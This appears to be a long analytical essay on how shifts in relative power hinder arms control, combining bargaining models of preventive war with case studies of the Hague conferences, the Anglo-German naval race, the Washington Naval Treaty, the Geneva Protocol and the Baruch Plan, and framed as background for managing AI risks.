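# Global power shifts and the management of risks from emerging technologies

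## Power shifts, preventive war and arms control: the basic ideas

A power shift is a change in one state's military and economic capabilities relative to a rival's. New technologies have driven many such shifts, and several of those technologies (poison gas, nuclear weapons, germ weapons and now artificial intelligence) also carry dangers that rivals share. Neither side wants a war started by a false alarm or an epidemic started in a laboratory. Why do rivals so often fail to limit the dangers they share when their relative power is changing?

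Political scientists have answered this question most fully for war. Their answer also applies to weapons and technology with few changes, because a state that cannot trust a growing rival to respect a peace settlement has much the same trouble trusting it to respect an arms treaty.

### Sources of power shifts, and the risks at stake

Relative power changes for three main reasons. One economy may grow faster than another, which gives its government more money for soldiers and weapons later, even if it buys none now. A state may invest in its own weapons. Or a technology may spread, as the laggard (the state behind in developing it) copies, buys or steals what the leader spent years inventing. These causes can overlap. For example, the Soviet Union got its first atomic bomb through both a huge programme of its own and espionage. The distinction still matters because governments can bargain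 over some of these causes more easily than others. Growth is hard to bargain over, since no government will agree to stay poor. A government can reverse a weapons programme, but it can also hide one. The leader can slow the spread of a technology by guarding its secrets or refusing to sell.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. They note that this creates a dilemma, because states may want to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

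AI is dual-use in this sense, and the debate about it uses some specialized terms. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein instead defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human labour across much of the economy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals.

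A dangerous technology can do harm by accident, as when a radar error looks like an attack, a germ leaks from a laboratory or an AI system pursues something its makers did not want. It can also do harm through misuse, when a terrorist group, a criminal or a government uses it to hurt people. Finally, it can change the incentives between states, even if it works as designed and no one sets out to do harm. A new weapon may give a rival reasons to arm, to hide its own work or to strike early. Rivals can often find common ground on preventing accidents, but agreeing to change these incentives is harder because each side would have to give up the advantage it seeks. The incentives can also make accidents more likely, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to skip tests.

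### The bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why wars happen at all, given the losses they cause. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and one of them would win a war over it with probability 0.3. If the fighting itself would cause each side losses equivalent to 0.05, war is worth 0.25 to that state and 0.65 to its rival. These add up to 0.9, so fighting destroys the equivalent of a tenth of the prize. Any peaceful split that gives the weaker state between 0.25 and 0.35 leaves both better off than war would. Such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses, so an explanation of war has to identify what keeps the two governments from agreeing on a split within it.

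Many familiar explanations of war do not explain why the parties could not have agreed on the likely result and avoided the losses from fighting. These include the lack of a world government ready to stop an attack and the fact that some states have expected to profit from war.

Fearon found two answers convincing. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japanese leaders knew far more than the Russians did about what their reformed army could do. They could not simply announce it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan. The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot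 bind itself now to keep the terms. (Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but thought this less persuasive, since states can usually add side-payments.)

The reasoning above treats a state as a single rational actor. Fearon argued that war can happen even between such states. He did not deny that leaders misjudge their chances, or that they sometimes start wars whose burdens fall on other people.

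### The commitment problem, with numbers

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one mechanism underlies many kinds of conflict, including coups, civil wars and wars between states. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, but nobody can enforce their promises about future shares. Each can use force to lock in part of the stream, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the amount each could lock in changes from one period to the next.

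A numerical example shows how this leads to war. The prize is worth 1 per period forever. Both states value a benefit next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period on. War is final, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 in every period from then on.

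If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p1 − 0.05) / 0.1,

which comes to 6.5 when p1 is 0.3. What could it get from peace? The most the riser can do in the first period is to hand over the entire prize, worth 1. From the second period on the riser can secure p2 − 0.05 per period by fighting, and it will not settle for less, so the decliner can keep at most 1 − p2 + 0.05. All those later periods together are worth nine times one period's share today. Peace therefore yields at most

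1 + 9(1 − p2 + 0.05).

| Riser's later chance of winning (p2) | Decliner's payoff from war now | Most that peace can pay the decliner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no shift) | 6.5 | 7.75 | A deal exists |
| 0.40 | 6.5 | 6.85 | A deal exists |
| about 0.44 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Threshold |
| 0.70 | 6.5 | 4.15 | The decliner attacks |

An attack for this reason is a preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to forestall an imminent attack. Here, a rise of 14 percentage points is enough to cause one, even though the rising side would still be the weaker of the two after that rise.

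A promise by the riser to stay generous would not be credible, because the riser would later gain by breaking it. When p2 is 0.7, the decliner would need about 0.61 of the prize in every later period to do as well as it could by fighting now. That would leave the riser 0.39, but by then it could get 0.65 by going to war. It would have every reason to ask for more, and the decliner would have every reason to give in. Both governments can foresee this. The riser also loses from a war now, which leaves it with only 2.5, when an enforceable promise might have given it 3 and the decliner 7. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point in words: both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the riser had become dominant.

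Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the whole stream after each side gets what it could win by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 6.5 − 2.5 = 1. When p2 is 0.7, the rising side can secure 5.85 by force in today's terms, up from 2.5. That is a shift of 3.35, well above the surplus, so bargaining breaks down.

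The speed of a power shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the riser's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 over eight periods, five percentage points at a time, a peaceful bargain becomes possible again. The riser can accept nothing for the first five periods, which lets the decliner collect up to about 7.05 in total across all periods, more than the 6.5 it would get from war. How destructive war is matters just as much. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.4 per period instead of 0.05, as one might assume for a nuclear war, war now is worth only 3 to the decliner, while peace can give it 4.6 even if the riser is certain to win any later war. No shift from p1 = 0.3, however large, then makes a preventive attack worthwhile.

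The exact threshold is only illustrative, because it depends on who gets the surplus. In Fearon's model the riser makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so after the shift it keeps the whole surplus and the decliner gets no more than it could win by fighting. With the same numbers, this lowers the threshold from 0.44 to about 0.34.

Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary felt most exposed. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon qualifies this explanation. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside,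 so the preventive motive probably did not cause the war by itself, but made them more willing to risk it.

The same logic applies to pre-emption. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example above assumes that one war solves it permanently. But many wars end in a settlement between two surviving states, which may then face the same problem again.

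### The security dilemma

The commitment problem arises even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Most do not, so an older idea, the security dilemma, also matters. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

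Jervis compares the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, those who stay go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others enough. The more he would lose by staying when another leaves, the less doubt it takes. Similarly, a state can wait for clear evidence of a rival's cheating if it could survive it, but has to react to the first ambiguous sign if one surprise attack could destroy it.

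The effect of technology depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Where attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even a government that wants only to keep what it has will buy the same arms as an aggressor and feel the same pressure to attack first. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Trench warfare later showed that they were wrong. Where defence is easier and the weapons look different, states can protect themselves without frightening others, and a government that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its aggressive aims. He thought that for most of history, defence has been easier but the weapons have been hard to tell apart.

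Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well foster arms races, but he argues that it does not explain war, because it does not show why two frightened governments could not strike a bargain. The disagreement matters for policy because openness and reassurance should help if the problem is mistaken fear. But if the rising state will in fact be able to demand more, reassurance about its present intentions does very little, and the parties have to address the shift in power itself.

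### Arms control and verification

Chadefaux (2011) starts from this last thought in *Bargaining over power* and asks why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength in return for peace. Fearon had noticed that it might want to. Chadefaux models two states that can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize, and in this model war never happens, however large or fast the coming shift. In the numbers above, holding the riser's later chance of winning at 0.43 would be enough to avoid war. The riser would not need to promise good behaviour, because it would lack the means to demand much more.

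The result turns the question of why wars happen into the question of why states cannot trade away power, so it is less optimistic than it sounds. Chadefaux offers several reasons: third parties, domestic politics, and the difficulty of exchanging one kind of capability for another. Economic growth is much harder to put into a treaty than a missile force.

Deals of this sort are usually called arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their use between states that may fight each other. The classic definition is broader. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, quoted in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, included all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Their definition covers hotlines and demilitarized zones. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the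 number of wars between states.

Governments want different things from arms control agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The pursuit of advantage fits the bargaining model well, because a state that expects to fall behind would like a limit that keeps it ahead, and its rival can see this.

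Arms control could save states a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Powell argues that this burden can also lead to war, because a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating only partly explains why agreements are so scarce, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. Verification is how the parties check on one another, using methods that range from satellite photographs to factory inspections. In the Coe and Vaynman model, a state keeps to a limit when it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by arming in secret, so better detection makes more deals possible. Better detection would also ease the commitment problem, since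 a state that cannot arm in secret can credibly bind itself. But inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see things that would help their own side in a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off.

### Does equality help or hurt?

These ideas support two quite different expectations about what happens as a laggard catches up.

On one view, cooperation is in danger when the laggard is close to catching up with the leader. The leader sees its advantage shrinking, so it may arm faster or consider striking while it still can. The laggard has little reason to sign a limit that would keep it in second place when waiting a few years would get it better terms. Hidden programmes increase the danger because the leader has to guess how close the laggard has come. Power transition theory also treats the overtaking of a dominant state as the moment of greatest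 danger.

On the other view, equality makes cooperation possible. A state that has become invulnerable by being much stronger than the rest has, in Jervis's phrase, "few hostages for its good behavior", and its neighbours arm in response. Such a state has little reason to accept limits on a weapon that only it possesses. Once two states can hurt each other about equally, both have something to gain from restraint. For rough equality to reduce tensions, Jervis adds, either defence must have the advantage or each side must be able to retaliate after any attack. Otherwise, both states may be tempted to strike first.

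The number of treaties does not show whether parity helps arms control, because Vaynman's 225 include both bargains between well-matched rivals and terms that victors imposed on the defeated. Theory helps only partly. In Powell's rule, the danger comes from the rate of change, so two states that have been equal for years have no commitment problem of this kind. The approach to equality may therefore be dangerous, while equality itself is fairly safe once both sides accept that it has arrived. If so, talks should tend to fail while the laggard is closing the gap and succeed only after it has closed. If the pessimists are entirely right, parity should not improve the prospects for talks. Agreements that a clear leader offered freely, on a weapon it alone possessed, would be evidence against the optimists.

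## Limits on warships and new weapons, 1899–1939

In 1898 the Russian government invited the other powers to a conference on armaments, which met at The Hague the next year. Much of the public expected disarmament. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that Russia wanted only to stop armaments from growing, while leaving existing levels and the balance of power alone. A freeze would have suited Russia because Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired quick-firing artillery, and the Russian war minister wanted to avoid the expense of matching it.

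Britain, with its small army and extensive industry, had the opposite interest. Its officials had argued since the 1860s that limits on new weapons would weaken it more than its rivals. The conference adopted three narrow bans, on expanding bullets, on dropping explosives from balloons and on shells filled with poison gas, but reached no agreement on military budgets, troop numbers or new guns.

### Bans on weapons that hardly existed

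The balloon ban passed unanimously in 1899, when no army had a balloon it could reliably steer. Russia wanted the ban to last ten years, but the delegates settled on five after an American captain argued that better balloons might one day make wars shorter and less expensive.

By the time of the second Hague conference, in 1907, the French army had an airship that had carried the prime minister around Paris, and a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour. *The Two Hague Conferences* (Hull, 1908) records that 29 states voted to renew the ban, 8 voted against and 7 abstained. France, Germany and Russia voted no. Britain, which had not ratified the first ban and did not yet have a working airship, now spoke in favour of a second. Japan abstained because it saw little use in a ban that applied towards some powers while it still had to prepare for air warfare against the others. Progress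 with airships does not explain every vote, since Russia had no lead in them and Germany had been willing to accept the ban if everyone else did.

The United States was the main opponent of the ban on gas. Its naval delegate, the strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could know whether gas shells would be crueller than other weapons, because nobody had a working one. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and he saw no logic in sparing men from gas when every navy was ready to drown hundreds of sailors by torpedoing their ship at night. In its instructions, his government had also questioned whether it was wise to restrain American inventors. Because support was not unanimous, Britain also voted no, but it joined the ban in 1907.

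The gas ban was easy to agree on because the weapon did not yet exist, but this also led its drafters to guess wrong about how armies would use it. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, and it bound the parties only in wars among themselves. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead. Hansard (1915) records that when a member of parliament asked the next month whether any convention forbade this, a British minister conceded that the terms covered only projectiles, although he thought the intention was obvious.

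### HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

Germany was far behind Britain at sea when Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its naval secretary, began to build a battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) gives the target as two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Many strategists believed that a fleet of that relative size had an even chance of winning. Until the fleet reached that size, Britain might destroy it. Tirpitz therefore had good reason to hide how large a fleet he wanted, as a rising state does when it fears a preventive war. He asked the German parliament for ships in stages, stayed vague about the final total and held that Germany should refuse to negotiate until it had finished building.

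The British battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, where earlier battleships could fire four, and its turbines could hold almost 21 knots, against 15 to 18 for typical older ships. Navies began to count only ships of the new type, so Britain's large stock of older battleships lost much of its value and Germany could restart the race not far behind. The American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning similar ships, according to John Abbatiello's article on the ship for 1914-1918-online. Britain therefore probably could not have prevented the new type by choosing not to build it first. Critics have nonetheless blamed Admiral John Fisher, who led the project, for throwing away the British lead.

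Britain's lead shrank quickly. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* counts nine British ships of the new types built or under construction in late 1907, against four German ones. A year later Britain had ten and Germany had nine. Germany had raised its pace to four ships a year, while Britain's Liberal government, which wanted money for pensions, had cut its own to two.

British ministers then began to suspect that Germany was secretly building even faster. In January 1909 they told the German ambassador that Germany might have 17 or even 21 of the new ships by 1912. In fact, German yards had gathered some materials early and were to begin one ship one month ahead of schedule. Tirpitz did not correct the estimate until March, when he told a German parliamentary committee that the number would be 13. This came too late to calm British fears, and the British Parliament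 eventually approved eight new ships in a single year.

The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that each side's naval attachés inspect the other's shipyards. The Germans refused. They did not much mind revealing how many ships they had, but Tirpitz wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs. This was an early case of the transparency-security trade-off, but it was probably not what prevented a treaty. Keefer argues in *Great Britain and naval arms control* that battleships took so long to build and were so easy to observe that governments already had a workable way to check limits on them.

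The larger obstacle was the ratio of British to German ships. In January 1909 Tirpitz drew up a plan under which Germany would build three ships a year and Britain no more than four. This would have added three ships to the existing German programme over nine years. Supporters of a big navy in Britain wanted two ships for every German one. Tirpitz later moved to 3:2, but he counted ships that Australia and New Zealand had offered to pay for, which Britain regarded as outside the ratio. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted a political bargain. In November 1909 he asked that each country promise to stay neutral if a third power attacked the other, which Britain thought incompatible with its understandings with France and Russia. The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in 1912 without success.

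Maurer's *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (1997) attributes the failure of arms control to incompatible aims: Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat, while Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane visit, adds that a political understanding would have required both states to accept the existing naval balance as legitimate. Neither state expected that it would have to accept the other's terms.

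Britain won the naval race because it was better able to raise money. It raised taxes on the rich to pay for both ships and pensions, which caused a constitutional crisis. In Germany, the chancellor tried to raise new taxes in 1909, lost the vote and resigned. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 of the new ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, still less than two-thirds of the British total. Bönker thinks the race badly damaged relations but did not cause the decision for war. He also reports that many naval historians now think Germany mattered less in British planning, which focused more on France and Russia until after 1906.

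### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes under way. The United States could have outbuilt the other two, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Japan was in a much weaker position. According to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it had 55% as many capital ships as the United States when talks began in 1921, but an economy only 18% as large.

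The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) gives both the capital ship tonnage each navy could keep at first and the long-term ceiling on that tonnage as new ships replaced old ones.

| | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
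| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings for the first three were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no party could begin building one for ten years. The parties had to make surplus ships useless for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

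Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In return, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, the United States and Britain agreed not to turn their Pacific islands into bases against Japan. The pledge exempted Hawaii, among other places. Without fortified bases in the Philippines or Guam, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its dockyards, so Japan's fleet was stronger near home than the 60% ratio suggests.

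The treaty had no inspectors and required the parties only to tell one another the names, dates and dimensions of replacement ships. Coe and Vaynman, who use these years as a case for their theory, quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Inspection mattered more for armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly change roles. But British officials also feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks had fallen. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

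The treaty allowed for changing circumstances. Any party could call a conference if it thought new conditions affected its naval security, and the United States was to arrange another after eight years to consider new technology. But amendments needed mutual agreement. A dissatisfied state could leave on two years' notice, though no earlier than the end of 1936, and its departure would end the treaty for everyone.

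### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's withdrawal

There was no limit on the number of warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have, and according to Naval Gazing (2018), the dispute became so heated that the delegates gave up on limiting the total. Navies that could not build battleships competed in large "treaty cruisers", and the maximum size soon became standard. The delegates also set no limit on submarines. Britain tried to ban them, but France objected. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that a separate treaty restricting how navies could use submarines had still not taken effect in 1927 because France had not ratified it.

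The treaty even helped make the aircraft carrier the next leading type of warship. It let each party convert two capital ships otherwise due for scrapping into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the United States and Japan both did so. The treaty did not count carriers below 10,000 tons, so Japan designed one to stay under that limit.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 broke down because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers. In London in 1930, the three main naval powers agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* also postponed new capital ships until after 1936. It allowed Japan the same submarine tonnage as the United States and 70% of the American tonnage in smaller cruisers and destroyers, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States softened this last limit by agreeing to build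 its heavy cruisers slowly.

Many Japanese naval officers saw the London terms as a betrayal. The chief of the naval general staff argued that the civilian government had overridden the navy's constitutional rights. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, who died the next year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931. Naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and over the next two years the navy minister pushed leading supporters of the treaties into retirement. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. They refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

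### Growth, ambition or domestic politics?

Economic growth explains little of the treaty's end, although one explanation is that growth and ambition outran the balance it froze in 1922. Japanese industry expanded quickly in the 1930s while the United States was in the Depression, but Japan never came close to having 60% of American output. If economic strength had determined who wanted to leave, the United States should have been the first to go, because the treaty held back American shipbuilding potential far more than Japanese. In 1940, with the limits gone, Congress passed a single law authorizing an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

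Japan's ambition is a better explanation. A fleet three-fifths the size of America's, with no American bases nearby, was adequate for defending Japan's own waters but less so for conquering territory in China and defying American objections.

Japan's change of aims, however, depended largely on who governed the country. Two admirals named Katō had attended the Washington conference. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, signed the treaty because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States. Katō Kanji, his chief naval aide, concluded from the same American industrial power that war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible. He led the naval staff's protest in 1930. By the time Japan withdrew from the treaty, his side had won the argument inside the navy, although the economic facts had hardly changed since the signing.

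Domestic politics therefore explains the timing better, though it was not the only cause. The United States had let its fleet fall well below the treaty limits, and in March 1934 Congress authorized building up to them. Japan's actual share of naval power would then have fallen even if every country complied. Japanese opponents of the limits could point to a real shift in power against Japan.

Another fixed ratio, agreed in 1935, failed faster. Britain accepted a German fleet up to 35% as large as its own, but Hitler renounced the deal in April 1939, before Germany had reached the limit in large ships. The deal mostly allowed a rising state to build what it already planned, though a ratio can restrain a state that would otherwise build more.

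These cases suggest that a fixed ratio can survive large differences in economic strength if each government prefers it to an open race. They also show that a state with the power to pull ahead will sometimes accept limits, as the United States did. But there are too few cases to show how large a power shift a ratio can withstand. Japan's aims, its government and American building plans all changed within a few years, so their effects can't be separated. The successful talks also differed from the failed Anglo-German ones in many ways. They took place soon after a world war, when treasuries were exhausted, and the two most likely enemies were separated by an ocean rather than the North Sea.

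### The Geneva Protocol

The powers took a different approach to gas. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods", but left states free to develop, produce and store both. A production ban would have been very hard to check. A 1923 League of Nations report warned that a state could easily disguise its preparations for chemical warfare, since much of the chemistry had ordinary industrial uses. Experts worked on broader prohibitions for the disarmament conference of 1932–1934, but the conference produced no treaty. The Trench traces a principle of today's chemical and biological weapons treaties to the conference's draft.

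Many parties to the Geneva Protocol, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against states outside the protocol or in reply to an enemy that used it first. In practice, the protocol was therefore a promise not to use gas first, which each side enforced with its own stocks. It also set no ratio between the parties' stocks, so they had none to dispute when their relative power changed.

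A country's protection from gas depended heavily on its ability to retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Britain and Germany both had gas when they entered the Second World War but never used it against each other in battle.

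## The American atomic monopoly and its end, 1945–1953

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany could each have answered a gas attack with gas, but no country could respond in kind when American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. American officials did not expect to keep this advantage for long. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written that September, Henry Stimson guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to learn to make the bomb. He thought the date mattered less than making sure the Soviet Union was a willing partner by then. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about two weeks before Stimson's minimum of four years had passed.

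Stimson feared a secret arms race, and one had already begun. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Meanwhile, under pressure from the public and the troops themselves, the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972). The Soviet Union kept large armies, so American leaders came to depend on the bomb just as they began to discuss giving it up.

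### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the new United Nations. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who headed a federal agency that ran dams and power stations, chaired the group. The group's plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

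The consultants first considered a scheme in which every government would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they unanimously rejected it. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs depend largely on the same mines and plants, so a state could go most of the way to a bomb without breaking its promise. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on people as well as instruments, and few good scientists would want the job. A government could also hide a new production method that the inspectors did not know to look for. States that suspected each other of cheating would also have a stronger motive to cheat.

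The alternative was to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do its own advanced research. States could still operate small research reactors under licence. The consultants thought this was manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The plan would also make inspection easier. Inspectors would not need to prove what a government meant to do with a plant, since any such plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 returned to inspecting plants that states own.)

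The plan could not stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants among several countries. A seizure would warn the other countries, which could then use the plants on their own soil to prepare for atomic war. Acheson saw the plan mainly as a warning device.

According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would have to begin with uranium supplies, but governments could negotiate most of the later steps. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and explain how to build a bomb only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to hold the talks might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. If the plan broke down during the transition, the existing plants would still be in the United States.

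Wu reports that the consultants had been reluctant to discuss stages because this implied distrust of other countries, but Acheson's committee insisted. One member, the scientific adviser Vannevar Bush, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union, with its large armies, in the stronger position.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be little time for debate. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable. The United States had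 itself wanted the veto when the powers drafted the UN Charter, so that others could not order American forces into action without its consent.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. The table combines Baruch's speech with the Soviet terms in the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
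|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the Authority, which surveys and takes control of uranium | A treaty bans making or using atomic weapons, and states destroy all stocks within three months |
| Next | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects other atomic work, with penalties that nobody can veto | Each state passes laws against violations within six months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its knowledge | States set up a system of control, and the Security Council veto remains |

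Either order of steps required one side to rely on a promise that the other might later have no reason to keep. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, put its plants under foreign management and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If a later president or Congress then decided that the safeguards were inadequate, the Soviet Union could have done little about it. The UN commission that was to decide when each stage was complete had twelve members, and ten of them sided with the United States in the main votes.

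Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspection. The Soviet Union could then have rejected inspection or vetoed any penalties, while keeping its army and its secret project. That July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

Exchanging concessions in small steps can ease a commitment problem because neither side risks much at once, but even the early steps were risky for the Soviet Union. The United States did not know enough about Soviet nuclear sites to bomb them accurately, and it would have learned much more from uranium surveys and inspections while it still had the bomb. This made the trade-off between transparency and security severe.

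### The votes, and why control failed

Neither side moved far. Gromyko told the commission in July that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. A Soviet scientific adviser warned Moscow in October that its delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for international inspection bodies. But the Soviet delegation would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants, and its proposals barely covered hidden plants.

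In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union voted against a second report in September 1947 and vetoed all the commission's reports in the Security Council in the summer of 1948. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The talks ended in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

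Baruch's veto clause made agreement harder. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". The clause also let Gromyko present his refusal as a defence of the UN Charter. Wu also faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. But a better draft would probably not have secured agreement, because the Soviet Union also objected to international ownership and to the American timetable.

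Mistrust was also a serious obstacle, but even with more trust, the Soviet Union would have gained by waiting a few years to bargain as a nuclear power instead of signing in 1946 as a state without a bomb. Holloway doubts that Stalin and his foreign minister thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb project, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either. Soviet ambition and the commitment problem led to the same result, and Gromyko's recollection does not distinguish their effects. Either way, the two states' unequal positions explain the failure better than the details of the plan do.

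The case does not fit neatly with either the optimistic or the pessimistic view of parity. The United States, the clear leader, offered to give up a weapon that only it had, which optimists about parity would find hard to explain. But the offer would have kept the United States ahead until the last step, and the Soviet Union refused to sign while it was catching up, as pessimists would expect.

### The American debate on preventive war

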